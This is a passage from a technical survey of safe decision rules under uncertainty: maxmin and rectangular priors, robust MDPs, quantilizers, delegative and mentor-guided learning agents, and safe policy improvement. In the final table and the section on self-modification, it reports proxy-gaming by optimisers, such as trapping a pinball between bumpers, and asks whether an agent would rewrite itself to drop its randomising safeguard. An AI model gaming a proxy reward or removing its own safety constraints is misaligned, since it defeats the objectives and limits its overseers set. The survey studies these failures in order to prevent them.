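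In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which appeared in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat this aversion to information as a sign that the usual Ellsberg choices are mistakes. They make a similar argument about sunk costs. Suppose the agent can pay a fee to add a prize on yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between betting on red and betting on black. Its best plan was to choose black if it paid the fee, since black and yellow together win two-thirds of the time, and red if it didn't. An agent with the willpower to keep to its plan therefore makes a choice that depends on whether it paid a fee it can't recover, for a prize it can no longer win.

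The agent could instead change how it updates. Suppose it planned to bet on black or yellow and, on learning that the ball isn't yellow, discards every prior with b below 1/3. Black then has a floor of 1/2 and red a floor of 2/5, so the agent keeps to its plan. But an agent with no prize on yellow would have planned to bet on red, and would have to retain some of the priors that the first agent discards to keep to that plan. The two agents have seen the same evidence about the urn but end up with different sets of priors. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) studies update rules for this pair of problems. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

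Hill (2020) replies that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formalisation removes its conflict with ambiguity. That may show that maxmin agents aren't irrational, but anyone who builds one must still decide how it updates. Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. So their examples are good evidence that maxmin has drawbacks over time, but they don't help an official who has no basis for choosing p.

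### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider keep Bayes' rule for each prior and change the set of priors instead. Each prior here consists of the probability of each announcement and the probabilities of the colours after each announcement. A set of priors is rectangular if combining the first part of one prior with the second part of others always gives a prior in the set. They prove that an agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

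The urn's original set isn't rectangular, because a single number b settles both the chance of yellow and the split between red and black. The smallest rectangular set that contains it uses one value of b for the chance of yellow and another for the split. The agent can then work backwards from the last announcement. In the worst case the chance of yellow is 1/6, so the floors are

- red or yellow: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2;
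- black or yellow: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The agent now prefers red or yellow both before and after the announcement, so it is consistent, but it no longer makes the choice that the theory was meant to explain. Its set also now includes priors that it knows to be false. The probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, although exactly a third of the balls are red.

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case. Elsewhere, they defend the larger set by distinguishing the set of probability laws an agent considers possible from the set it uses to rank plans, which also reflects the agent's backward reasoning. The distinction is fair, but it means that nobody can check a rectangular set just by comparing it with the evidence. The set also depends on what the agent expects to learn, and when. If the announcement revealed whether the ball is red, the original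 set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is known and only the split between black and yellow is uncertain.

Requiring that an agent can plan by working backwards restricts other ambiguity-averse rules too. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that, under the usual extension of monotonicity to choices over time, such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same utility in every state doesn't change its attitude to ambiguity. Maxmin expected utility and the exponential version of the smooth rule have this property, but smooth rules with other concave functions generally don't.

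### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition law for each state s and action a belongs to some set 𝒯(s, a). If the adversary can choose from each of these sets separately, the whole set of environments is rectangular and the agent can plan with a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − λ)R(s) + λ × max over a of min over T in 𝒯(s, a) of Σ T(t)V(t).

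An ordinary MDP uses a single T instead of the minimum. V(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can guarantee from s, and the agent can calculate it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed this approach in 2005.

A rectangular set of probabilities gives the agent a simple calculation and a consistent plan, but the agent loses any benefit from knowing that the same unknown number applies every month. Suppose medicine A is useful in any given month with probability p, and medicine B with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the ministry buys A in the first month and B in the second, it expects exactly one useful purchase, whatever p is. A rectangular set also allows p to be 0.2 in the first month and 0.8 in the second, so the guaranteed expected number of useful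 purchases falls from 1 to 0.4.

An agent with a fixed set of probabilities for each state never learns. Epstein and Schneider describe an ambiguous random walk in which the probability of an upward step always lies somewhere in the same interval, even after a thousand upward steps in a row. They also give examples in which the interval depends on history and widens after a surprise, so rectangularity doesn't rule out learning, but the modeller has to specify how the sets respond to evidence.

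Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that the robust methods of 2005 assume the agent already knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. To learn them by itself, the agent would have to experience the failures it is supposed to avoid.

### Why a quantilal agent can keep randomising

A quantilal agent randomises, and people have long argued that any sufficiently capable agent would stop doing so. An agent with an ordinary utility function gains nothing by randomising, so if it sometimes takes worse actions, it could do better by rewriting itself to take only the best action. If this argument is right, quantilizers work only until they can change their own programs.

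The forum writer Diffractor answers this objection in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. Because a quantilal agent plans for the worst of a set of utility functions, it can gain from randomising and has no reason to rewrite itself at the planning stage. The difficulty comes later, when it has seen some history h and could plan afresh. Diffractor's update rule replaces each utility function V in the set with

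(V's contribution from histories that avoid h) + (probability of h) × (expected V after h).

The first term depends on what the agent would have done if h hadn't happened. It is now constant, but it differs between utility functions, so it affects which one is worst. The sum is the expected value of V for the whole policy. An agent that maximises the updated worst case therefore chooses the continuation that was best from the start, and no other objective would have led to a better overall policy.

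In the example with ten vaccination plans, the ministry draws from the top four and gets plan 7. One of the plans has a fault that takes 9 off its utility. The table includes the contributions of the other three possible draws, which had a combined probability of 3/4.

| | Fault in plan 10 | Fault in plan 9 | Fault in plan 8 | Fault in plan 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the other draws | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
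| Total if the ministry keeps plan 7 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Total if it switches to plan 10 | 4.75 | 7 | 7 | 9.25 |

The ministry keeps plan 7 because doing so has the higher minimum. A fault in plan 7 would have done no harm after the other draws, so the ministry can accept the risk of that fault now. A fault in plan 10 would already have hurt the ministry after one of those draws, and switching to plan 10 would double its exposure to that fault.

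The calculation requires the ministry to care about three draws that it knows didn't happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs applies here too, since two ministries with the same plan in hand and the same evidence could choose differently because of what each would have done after a different draw. But an agent that ignores the other draws foreseeably ends up with a guarantee of 1 instead of 6.25. Accepting the odd dependence seems better than accepting the lower guarantee, at least when the agent can work out what it would have done.

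Rectangularity does not help a quantilal agent. If the set of utility functions were rectangular with respect to the draw, the adversary could place a different fault after each outcome of the draw, and mixing would again be worse than choosing plan 10 outright.

In a known MDP, the agent can avoid the update by computing a stationary quantilal policy at the start and following it. The update matters if the agent replans midway. It also assumes a known environment, so it doesn't give the agent a way to learn one.

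### Traps

Theorists measure learning by comparing an agent with one that knew the true environment from the start. The difference in their expected utility is the agent's regret. An agent learns if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it plans over longer periods.

Some environments make this impossible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In the first environment, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, and action b leads to a trap, a state where every later reward is 0. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. If an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in first chooses a with probability x, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − x in the first environment and x in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the environments the agent loses, on average, at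 least half of what it could have earned, however long it runs.

No decision rule avoids this problem. A Bayesian with equal weights expects to lose half whatever it does, and a maximin agent that tosses a fair coin guarantees only half. Most results on learning get round the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and, after each one, either reset the agent to its starting state or stop counting losses from past mistakes. Kosoy points out that many algorithms with guarantees of the second kind explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they meet. Such exploration is acceptable in a board game but not in surgery or spacecraft control.

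An agent can avoid traps only if it has some prior knowledge of them. People often have such knowledge without being able to write it down, so Kosoy has the agent ask a person. At each step the agent can act for itself or delegate the choice to an adviser, and in either case it sees the action and the result. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still available.
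- The adviser takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number ε.

An adviser can meet both conditions and still perform badly. If no action is a trap, even an adviser who acts at random meets them. The agent therefore has to learn and can't delegate forever.

Kosoy's agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing an MDP with a policy that the adviser might be following there. It picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser could take that action in the current state under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards hypotheses whose probability falls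 very low.

In the two-action example, the agent delegates only once, because the adviser takes a in the first environment and b in the second, so its choice reveals the safe action. In general, regret tends to zero as the discount factor λ approaches 1, while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − λ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, an agent that plans over about 10,000 steps would delegate about 10 times.

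The first condition is hard to meet, because most people make an irreversible mistake at some point. Kosoy has proposed dropping it by using a quantilal agent that takes the adviser's policy as its baseline and learns that policy over time. The adviser could then occasionally fall into traps, and the regret bound would include a term for how often that happened.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent combines the three ideas compared here, a Bayesian mixture, a worst case over a set, and a trusted policy. Its environment may depend on the entire past, and the agent assumes only that the true environment is on a countable list. It gives each environment a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it adds environments to a set in descending order of weight until they cover a fraction β of the total, then finds the policy with the highest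 minimum value across the set. A larger β brings more environments into the set and makes the agent more cautious.

Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do there. It lets the mentor act if that value exceeds the agent's own guaranteed value by more than a random margin, or if that guaranteed value is zero. They prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

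Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ be the true environment. The list also contains an environment that behaves just like μ until E happens and gives a reward of zero for ever afterwards. No observation can count against this environment relative to μ before E happens, so its weight stays at a fixed multiple c of μ's weight. If β is high enough, it stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

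1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of μ. The designers don't need to describe E, or even to think of it, provided that recognising it takes no more computation than the environments on the list allow.

The required β may be very close to 1. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs a set that leaves out at most one part in two million of the agent's beliefs. If the mentor acts alone for a while and the weight of the true environment rises to 0.9, a β of 0.99996 is enough. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent is as unlikely to cause an unprecedented cure as an unprecedented disaster.

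Still, the agent does more than imitate the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time, whatever β is. So β doesn't set a distance from the mentor the way the penalty weight η sets a distance from the baseline. If the mentor often takes an action, the agent can take it any number of times, whereas a quantilal agent is penalized for every increase in the maximum ratio.

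Cohen and Hutter's guarantees don't cover how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and in general nobody could run the agent because it has far too many environments to consider. The agent also chooses a new set of environments at every step, and these sets need not be rectangular, so it may abandon an earlier plan, as the maxmin agent does in the urn example.

### Learning when the worst case is part of the hypothesis

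Infra-Bayesian agents face a harder problem, since even a correct hypothesis leaves part of the environment unspecified. Kosoy has suggested judging which rules suit them by learnability. A rule meets this test for a given class of hypotheses if, when the agent plans far enough ahead, a single policy does nearly as well by the rule's own standard as the best policy for whichever hypothesis is correct.

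Maximin passes for finite classes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. A Hurwicz rule that puts fixed weights on the best and worst expected rewards also passes. So does any rule that never scores a hypothesis lower for leaving more open, although such a rule in effect assumes the environment will help the agent. But an agent that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another generally can't learn. Nobody knows whether any other continuous rules pass. If none do, maximin will have a justification based on what an agent can achieve, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's justification is based on which preferences seem reasonable.

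Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, work out how fast a maximin agent can learn. Each of their models assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. One of their examples is a household robot, whose own movements follow fairly stable probabilities while the people around it do not. The environment may pick any distribution in the set at each round and may react to everything the agent has done. For a model M, regret over T rounds is

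T × (the best reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew M) − (the agent's expected total reward).

This standard is lower than the one in ordinary learning theory, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. For some robust MDPs, regret against that higher standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Learning still helps under the lower standard, because several models may be true of the same environment. An agent with low regret for all of these models earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

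To learn, the agent must estimate what each action will lead to. Appel and Kosoy's method makes these estimates with something like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. The odds are set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the forecasts' total error must be limited.

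Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be too high. Suppose a true model guarantees only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so that model's bettor never profits. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the agent forecasts too high a reward.

For robust MDPs with episodes of length H, S states and A actions, their regret bound over T episodes grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

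H × √(S³AT).

The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million lowers the new bound on average regret per episode by a factor of about 10, compared with about 4.6 for the old one. The method isn't computationally efficient, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match its dependence on T is an open problem. Each episode starts from the same state, so the bound doesn't cover mistakes that carry over from one episode to the next.

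## What each rule guarantees in a partly known environment

The quantilal, maximin and Bayesian rules each give a guarantee for a single choice in a partly known environment, but the guarantees cover different quantities and rest on different assumptions. A ministry choosing a vaccination plan for one winter needs such a guarantee. Regret bounds for learning agents would not be enough, because they describe averages over thousands of episodes.

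| Rule | Guarantee | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilal | Expected loss is at most 1/q times the baseline's | The baseline's own loss is tolerable |
| Maxmin expected utility | Expected utility is at least the maxmin value | The set of priors contains the true distribution |
| Bayesian | Regret in an environment with prior weight w is at most the average regret divided by w | The prior gives the true environment a reasonable weight |

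### Three short proofs

The quantilal rule guarantees Taylor's limit on expected loss, which follows from multiplying both sides of ξ(a) ≤ ζ(a)/q by the loss from each action a and summing over all actions. The loss can be any non-negative quantity, such as money lost, deaths or the chance of falling into a trap.

The bound is proportional to the baseline's expected loss, so if the baseline causes a disaster 1% of the time, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The loss must also be counted without subtracting hidden benefits. Carey considers a weaker assumption, under which the proxy overstates the baseline's utility by at most k on average but may understate any single action by up to c. Hidden benefits in the baseline may then offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits. This lowers the guarantee by c × (1/q − 1).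 With k = 0.9 and c = 1, the ministry's mixture of its top four plans guarantees 4.75 instead of 6.25, and keeping six plans would be better, with a guarantee of 5.33. If c has no limit, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

For maxmin expected utility, let f be the chosen act and v its lowest expected utility over the set of distributions. If the true distribution is in the set, the true expected utility of f is at least v, because v is the minimum over the set. The proof does not apply if the true distribution is outside the set. Manski notes that decision theory treats as impossible any state the planner hasn't listed, so it does not allow for "unknown unknowns".

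The Bayesian guarantee depends on the fact that regret is never negative. Let Rᵢ be the agent's regret in environment i, and let R̄ be the average Σ wᵢRᵢ. A single term of a sum of non-negative terms can't exceed the whole sum, so wᵢRᵢ ≤ R̄ and therefore

Rᵢ ≤ R̄/wᵢ.

The Bayesian choice maximises average utility, which also minimises the average regret R̄, because the best utility available in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does.

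The school study from the Bayesian example shows how loose this limit can be. The ministry gives a weight of 0.4 to "the vaccine blocks transmission", and it starts with schoolchildren only after a low count. If the vaccine does block transmission, the ministry gets a low count 60% of the time and averages 74, 16 less than the best available. If the vaccine protects only the vaccinated, the ministry averages 34, 6 less than the best. Its average regret is 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10. The bound therefore limits regret to 10/0.4 = 25 in the first case and 10/0.6 ≈ 16.7 in the second, well above the actual regrets of 16 and 6.

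If a thousand environments are equally likely, an average regret of 0.1 guarantees only that regret in any one of them is at most 100. The bound is more useful for an agent that learns in an environment without traps, because the agent's average regret per step still shrinks towards zero when divided by w, the environment's fixed prior probability. For a single decision, the bound depends heavily on w.

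### The ten plans on one scale

The example with ten equally common vaccination plans puts the rules side by side. The plans have proxy utilities from 1 to 10, and one of them has a fault that takes 9 off its true value. Let E be a strategy's expected proxy utility. If the fault is in plan i, the strategy is worth E − 9ξ(i). Each measure in the table follows from this:

- The guaranteed value is E minus 9 times the largest probability the strategy gives any plan.
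- If the fault is equally likely to be in any plan, the strategy averages E − 0.9, because its probabilities add up to 1.
- The best available plan is worth 9 if the fault is in plan 10, and 10 otherwise. Regret is therefore 9 − E + 9ξ(10) in the first case and 10 − E + 9ξ(i) in the others.

| Rule | Strategy | E | Guaranteed value | Average under an even prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
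| Bayesian, even prior | Plan 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 8 |
| Restricted Bayes, floor of 5 | Plans 10 and 9 equally | 9.5 | 5 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Minimax regret | Plan 10 with probability 1/3; plans 9, 8 and 7 with 2/9 each | 8.67 | 5.67 | 7.77 | 3.33 |
| Quantilal | Plans 10, 9, 8 and 7 equally | 8.5 | 6.25 | 7.6 | 3.75 |
| Baseline | All ten equally | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The quantilal and maximin rules share the same row. The regrets hold for every permitted pattern of hidden costs, because an adversary can't cause more regret by splitting the cost between plans than by choosing the worst single fault.

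Restricted Bayes maximises the even-prior average among strategies that guarantee a floor of 5. If it chooses plan 10 with probability x, where x is at least 1/2, and plan 9 otherwise, then E = 9 + x and the guaranteed value is 9 + x − 9x = 9 − 8x. This is at least 5 when x is at most 1/2, so the best choice is x = 1/2, an even mixture of the two plans, which is a 0.2-quantilizer. In this problem, a Bayesian with an even prior and a floor always quantilizes, and the floor determines q. Raising the floor to 6.25 produces the quantilal mixture.

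To minimise its largest regret, the agent sets the probabilities of the plans it uses so that its regret is the same whichever one is faulty. A fault in plan 10 lowers the best available value by 1, so the agent can give plan 10 a probability 1/9 higher than each of the others. With four plans, plan 10 gets 3/9 and the other three get 2/9 each. All four regrets are then 3.33, compared with 3.56 when the agent uses three plans and 3.38 when it uses five.

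No strategy can achieve a lower maximum regret. Under the adversary's equilibrium prior, plan 10 has the fault with probability 0.42, so the best available plan is worth 9.58 on average, while no strategy averages more than 6.25. Every strategy's average regret is therefore at least 3.33, and its maximum regret can't be less than its average.

Compared with always choosing plan 10, restricted Bayes gives up 0.5 of the even-prior average and raises the guaranteed value by 4. Moving from restricted Bayes to the quantilal mixture gives up another 1 and raises the guarantee by only 1.25. In this example, most of the protection requires only a small loss in the average, so a ministry that only half believes in the worst case has good reason to stop at the two plans of restricted Bayes. Following the baseline is harder to defend, because the quantilal mixture, the minimax-regret mixture and restricted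 Bayes all beat it on every measure.

### A cap that doesn't depend on the environment

In a sequential problem, the ministry may not know how its environment responds to its actions. Let a history h be a series of states and actions x₀, a₀, x₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability under a policy π is

ζ₀(x₀) × π(a₀ | x₀) × T(x₁ | x₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | x₀, a₀, x₁) × …

The baseline σ gives the same product with σ in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting distribution and every transition probability, and leaves only the ratios of action probabilities:

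Pr_π(h)/Pr_σ(h) = [π(a₀ | x₀)/σ(a₀ | x₀)] × [π(a₁ | x₀, a₀, x₁)/σ(a₁ | x₀, a₀, x₁)] × …

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula for stationary policies, to estimate how well a new policy would do from records of an old one. The cancellation also works if the environment's response depends on the whole past.

A quantilal rule can limit an agent's losses in an environment it doesn't understand. The agent treats a complete policy, which fixes what to do after every possible history, as a single action. A baseline that chooses randomly at each step could make all its random choices in advance, so following it is the same as drawing one such policy at random. The agent ranks these policies using its model of the environment and draws from the best fraction q, so it is at most 1/q times as likely as the baseline to follow any particular policy. In any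 environment, the probability of a history is an average over the policies the agent might draw, so no history becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. The expected value of any loss that depends on the history is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. Carey's experiments use the same framework, with whole policies as the actions.

The model affects only how policies are ranked. If it is wrong, the agent may draw policies that are no better than the baseline's average, or somewhat worse, but the bound on losses still holds.

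### What happens over many steps

The whole-policy cap leaves the agent little freedom. Suppose the coin-tossing baseline from the earlier example makes ten turns, and each left turn scores 1 on the proxy. The baseline averages 5, while an agent with q = 1/2, which draws from the best half of the possible sequences, averages 6.23. Over 1,000 turns, the agent would average only about 513, against the baseline's 500, so in a long task it does little more than imitate the baseline.

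An agent that quantilizes at each step with q = 1/2 always turns left and scores 10. But the ratios multiply, so its ten left turns are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline has a 0.1% chance of falling into a trap, quantilizing over whole policies caps the agent's risk at 0.2%, while quantilizing at each step caps it at 102%, which rules nothing out. If ten left turns are the only way into the trap, the step-by-step agent falls in every time. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers behave poorly.

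The agent could spread a total factor of 2 over the ten steps by allowing a ratio of 1.072 at each. It would then turn left with probability 0.536 at each step and average 5.36 left turns, so choosing among whole sequences gives a much better result for the same total factor.

The growth persists if we average the ratios instead of taking the largest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that each step multiplies the mean square of the history ratio by 1 plus the state-dependent χ² divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For an agent that keeps exactly the best half of the actions at each step, that factor is 2, so the mean square also reaches 1,024 after ten steps.

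This affects how well the ministry can check a new policy against old records. In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) estimate the new policy's expected utility by weighting each recorded run by its history ratio, and prove a lower bound on the true value. Suppose utilities lie between −1 and 1, and the ministry fixed the policy before looking at its 1,000 independent baseline runs. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.19 below the estimate when the mean square is 2, and 4.4 below it when the mean square is 1,024. Neither bound accounts for hidden costs that the recorded utilities miss.

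Metelli and colleagues limit the mean square because they find a finite maximum ratio too restrictive for continuous actions. If the baseline's actions follow a normal distribution, for example, a cap on the maximum ratio rules out any normal distribution with a wider spread.

### Why an occupancy cap needs the transitions

Kosoy's version of the quantilal rule caps the ratio of the time the agent spends in each state to the time the baseline spends there. This is weaker than capping the ratio of their probabilities for each history. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that the ratio of two policies' probabilities of being in a state at a given step is an average of history ratios, taken over the histories by which the baseline reaches that state. An average can't exceed its largest term, so if an agent's history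 ratios are at most 1/q, the ratio of time spent in each state is also at most 1/q in every environment.

The converse is false. A policy can visit every state as often as the baseline does and still make some sequences of moves much more likely, as Liu and colleagues show with an example of states arranged in a circle. Suppose the baseline moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the agent moves anticlockwise with probability 0.6. If both start at a random point, they spend the same share of time in every state, so the occupancy ratio is 1. Yet ten anticlockwise moves in a row are about 58 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the baseline. An occupancy cap therefore lets the agent reverse direction without penalty, which is safe if the hidden costs depend only on the state.

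But the agent can calculate its occupancy only if it knows the transitions. In the three-state example, the quantilal policy used a new action, d, because d led only to states that the baseline already visited. If the ministry is wrong about d and d leads to a trap, the agent falls in every time, although the baseline never did. A history cap forbids d, and so does the single-choice rule.

Liu and colleagues offer a partial remedy by estimating the occupancy ratio from the baseline's records without first fitting a model of the transitions. In the long-run average case, they look for a number w(s) for each state such that, for every next state t,

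w(t) = the average of w(s) × π(a | s)/σ(a | s) over the baseline's arrivals in t.

Only the correct ratios satisfy this condition, up to a common factor. The method then searches for the w that does best against test functions chosen to expose violations, which is itself a minimax problem. The records can support an occupancy cap for actions that the baseline sometimes takes, but they contain nothing about d.

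### Guaranteed improvement on a baseline

An agent can also use its baseline as a standard to beat. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the agent knows the rewards and a set of transition laws that contains the true one. Writing V(π, T) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under law T, they solve

max over π of min over T of [V(π, T) − V(σ, T)].

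The baseline scores zero against itself, so the maximum is at least zero. The chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the baseline if the true law is in the set.

Petrik and colleagues' rule compares the new policy with the baseline under the same transition law, so it is much less cautious than the usual test, which compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy improves a step the agent understands well, while a later, uncertain step affects both policies equally. The new policy earns 11 or −9, depending on the transition law, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The usual test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10. Petrik and colleagues' rule accepts it because it earns 1 more than the baseline under either law.

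The rule sometimes needs to randomise, for the same reason as a quantilal agent. In another example, one new policy gains 1 under the first law and nothing under the second, and a second policy does the reverse. Neither guarantees any improvement by itself, but an even mixture of the two guarantees an improvement of 1/2.

In the problem with ten vaccination plans, this rule and the quantilal rule agree. Each unit of average hidden cost under the baseline lowers the baseline's value by η and lets the adversary lower the agent's value by at least as much. The adversary therefore always uses its full budget, which fixes the baseline's value at 5.5 − 0.9 = 4.6. The strategy with the highest guaranteed value, 6.25, then also has the highest guaranteed improvement, 6.25 − 4.6 = 1.65. Petrik and colleagues have a similar result for transitions. If the agent knows exactly what the baseline's actions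 lead to, the baseline's value is a constant, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP that the agent can solve in polynomial time.

Without that knowledge, the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always solves it. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the baseline's actions and uncertain for all others. They tested it on a grid problem based on customers using a website, averaging the results over 40 runs. With few samples, it did much better than the alternatives, while planning with the estimated model alone could do far worse than the baseline. The approximation is reasonable when the baseline produced most of the data, but it loses the formal guarantee if the model of the baseline is wrong.

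Later work on safe policy improvement estimates the model from records of the baseline and asks for a guarantee with high probability. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the requirement as

Pr[V(new policy) ≥ V(baseline) − slack] ≥ 1 − δ.

The slack allows the new policy to be slightly worse than the baseline, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a common method, called baseline bootstrapping, that departs from the baseline only where there is enough data. Suppose the baseline takes actions a, b and c in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the records contain 30, 18 and 12 examples. If the method requires more than 15 examples of an action before changing its probability, it keeps c at 0.2 and moves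 the remaining 0.8 to whichever of a and b looks better. With ten times as much data, it could give any one of the three a probability of 1.

A quantilal agent's cap doesn't relax in this way, because it guards against errors in the reward function, which more records of transitions won't reveal. Petrik and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function, as do Galesloot and colleagues. Their guarantees protect a ministry that misjudges how infection spreads, but not one whose reward function counts hospital admissions and ignores lost school days.

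Galesloot and colleagues point out that baseline bootstrapping also needs a baseline that is already safe, because the method only compares the new policy with the old one. They add a shield, which removes any action whose worst-case chance of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state is too low. The designer must list the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible, and the agent estimates an interval for each transition probability from its data. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

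This approach has difficulty with rare traps because narrow intervals require many observations. For each transition, the interval extends √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where N is the number of times the agent has seen that action in that state. With δ = 0.001, 10,000 observations give a margin of about 2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 3.8 million. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical methods can give tighter intervals, but the agent would still need data on each action separately. A whole-policy cap requires only the baseline's overall risk. If 3,000 independent baseline runs have passed without a disaster, the ministry can be 95% confident that the baseline's risk is at most 0.1% per run, and with q = 1/2 the ministry's own risk is then at most 0.2%.

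## What happens when the baseline, the set or the prior is wrong

A quantilizer can lose some or all of its guarantee when overstatements of some plans cancel understatements of others in the baseline's average. Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee when the net overstatement under the baseline is at most k.

| What else the agent knows | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
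| The proxy never understates an action by more than c | Quantilizing |
| The proxy never overstates an action by more than c | Maximising the proxy or following the baseline |
| Nothing | Following the baseline |

Suppose that, for the ten equally common vaccination plans with k = 0.9, the model never overstates a plan by more than c but may understate one by any amount. Plan 10 guarantees 10 − c, and following the baseline guarantees 4.6. The even mixture of the top four plans guarantees only 8.5 − c, because the model may overstate all four by c and understate the other six by enough to balance the average. The ministry should choose plan 10 if c is below 5.4 and follow the baseline otherwise.

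The proof for other cases is similar. Any strategy is a mixture of the baseline and some distribution that omits at least one of the baseline's actions. The adversary can overstate the value of every action in that distribution by c and use the omitted actions to balance the average. The strategy's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the guarantees from maximising and from imitating the baseline, so it can't exceed the better of the two.

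If errors have no limit in either direction, every departure from the baseline is dangerous. Suppose the model overstates plan 10 by 1,000 and understates plan 1 by 1,000. The baseline still averages 5.5, but the top-four mixture averages 8.5 − 250 = −241.5. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the baseline does and another less often. The adversary can therefore make the model overstate the first and understate the second, with errors as large as it likes, without changing the baseline's average.

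A limit on the mean absolute error, as in the game where the agent could decline to act, restores the quantilal bound because errors can no longer cancel. In the last example the absolute errors average 200, so a limit of 0.9 would rule the example out. To check this limit, the ministry has to compare predicted with actual admissions plan by plan, because errors may cancel in the totals.

### Three simulated tasks

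Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, using five random seeds per experiment. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the proxy maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
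| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

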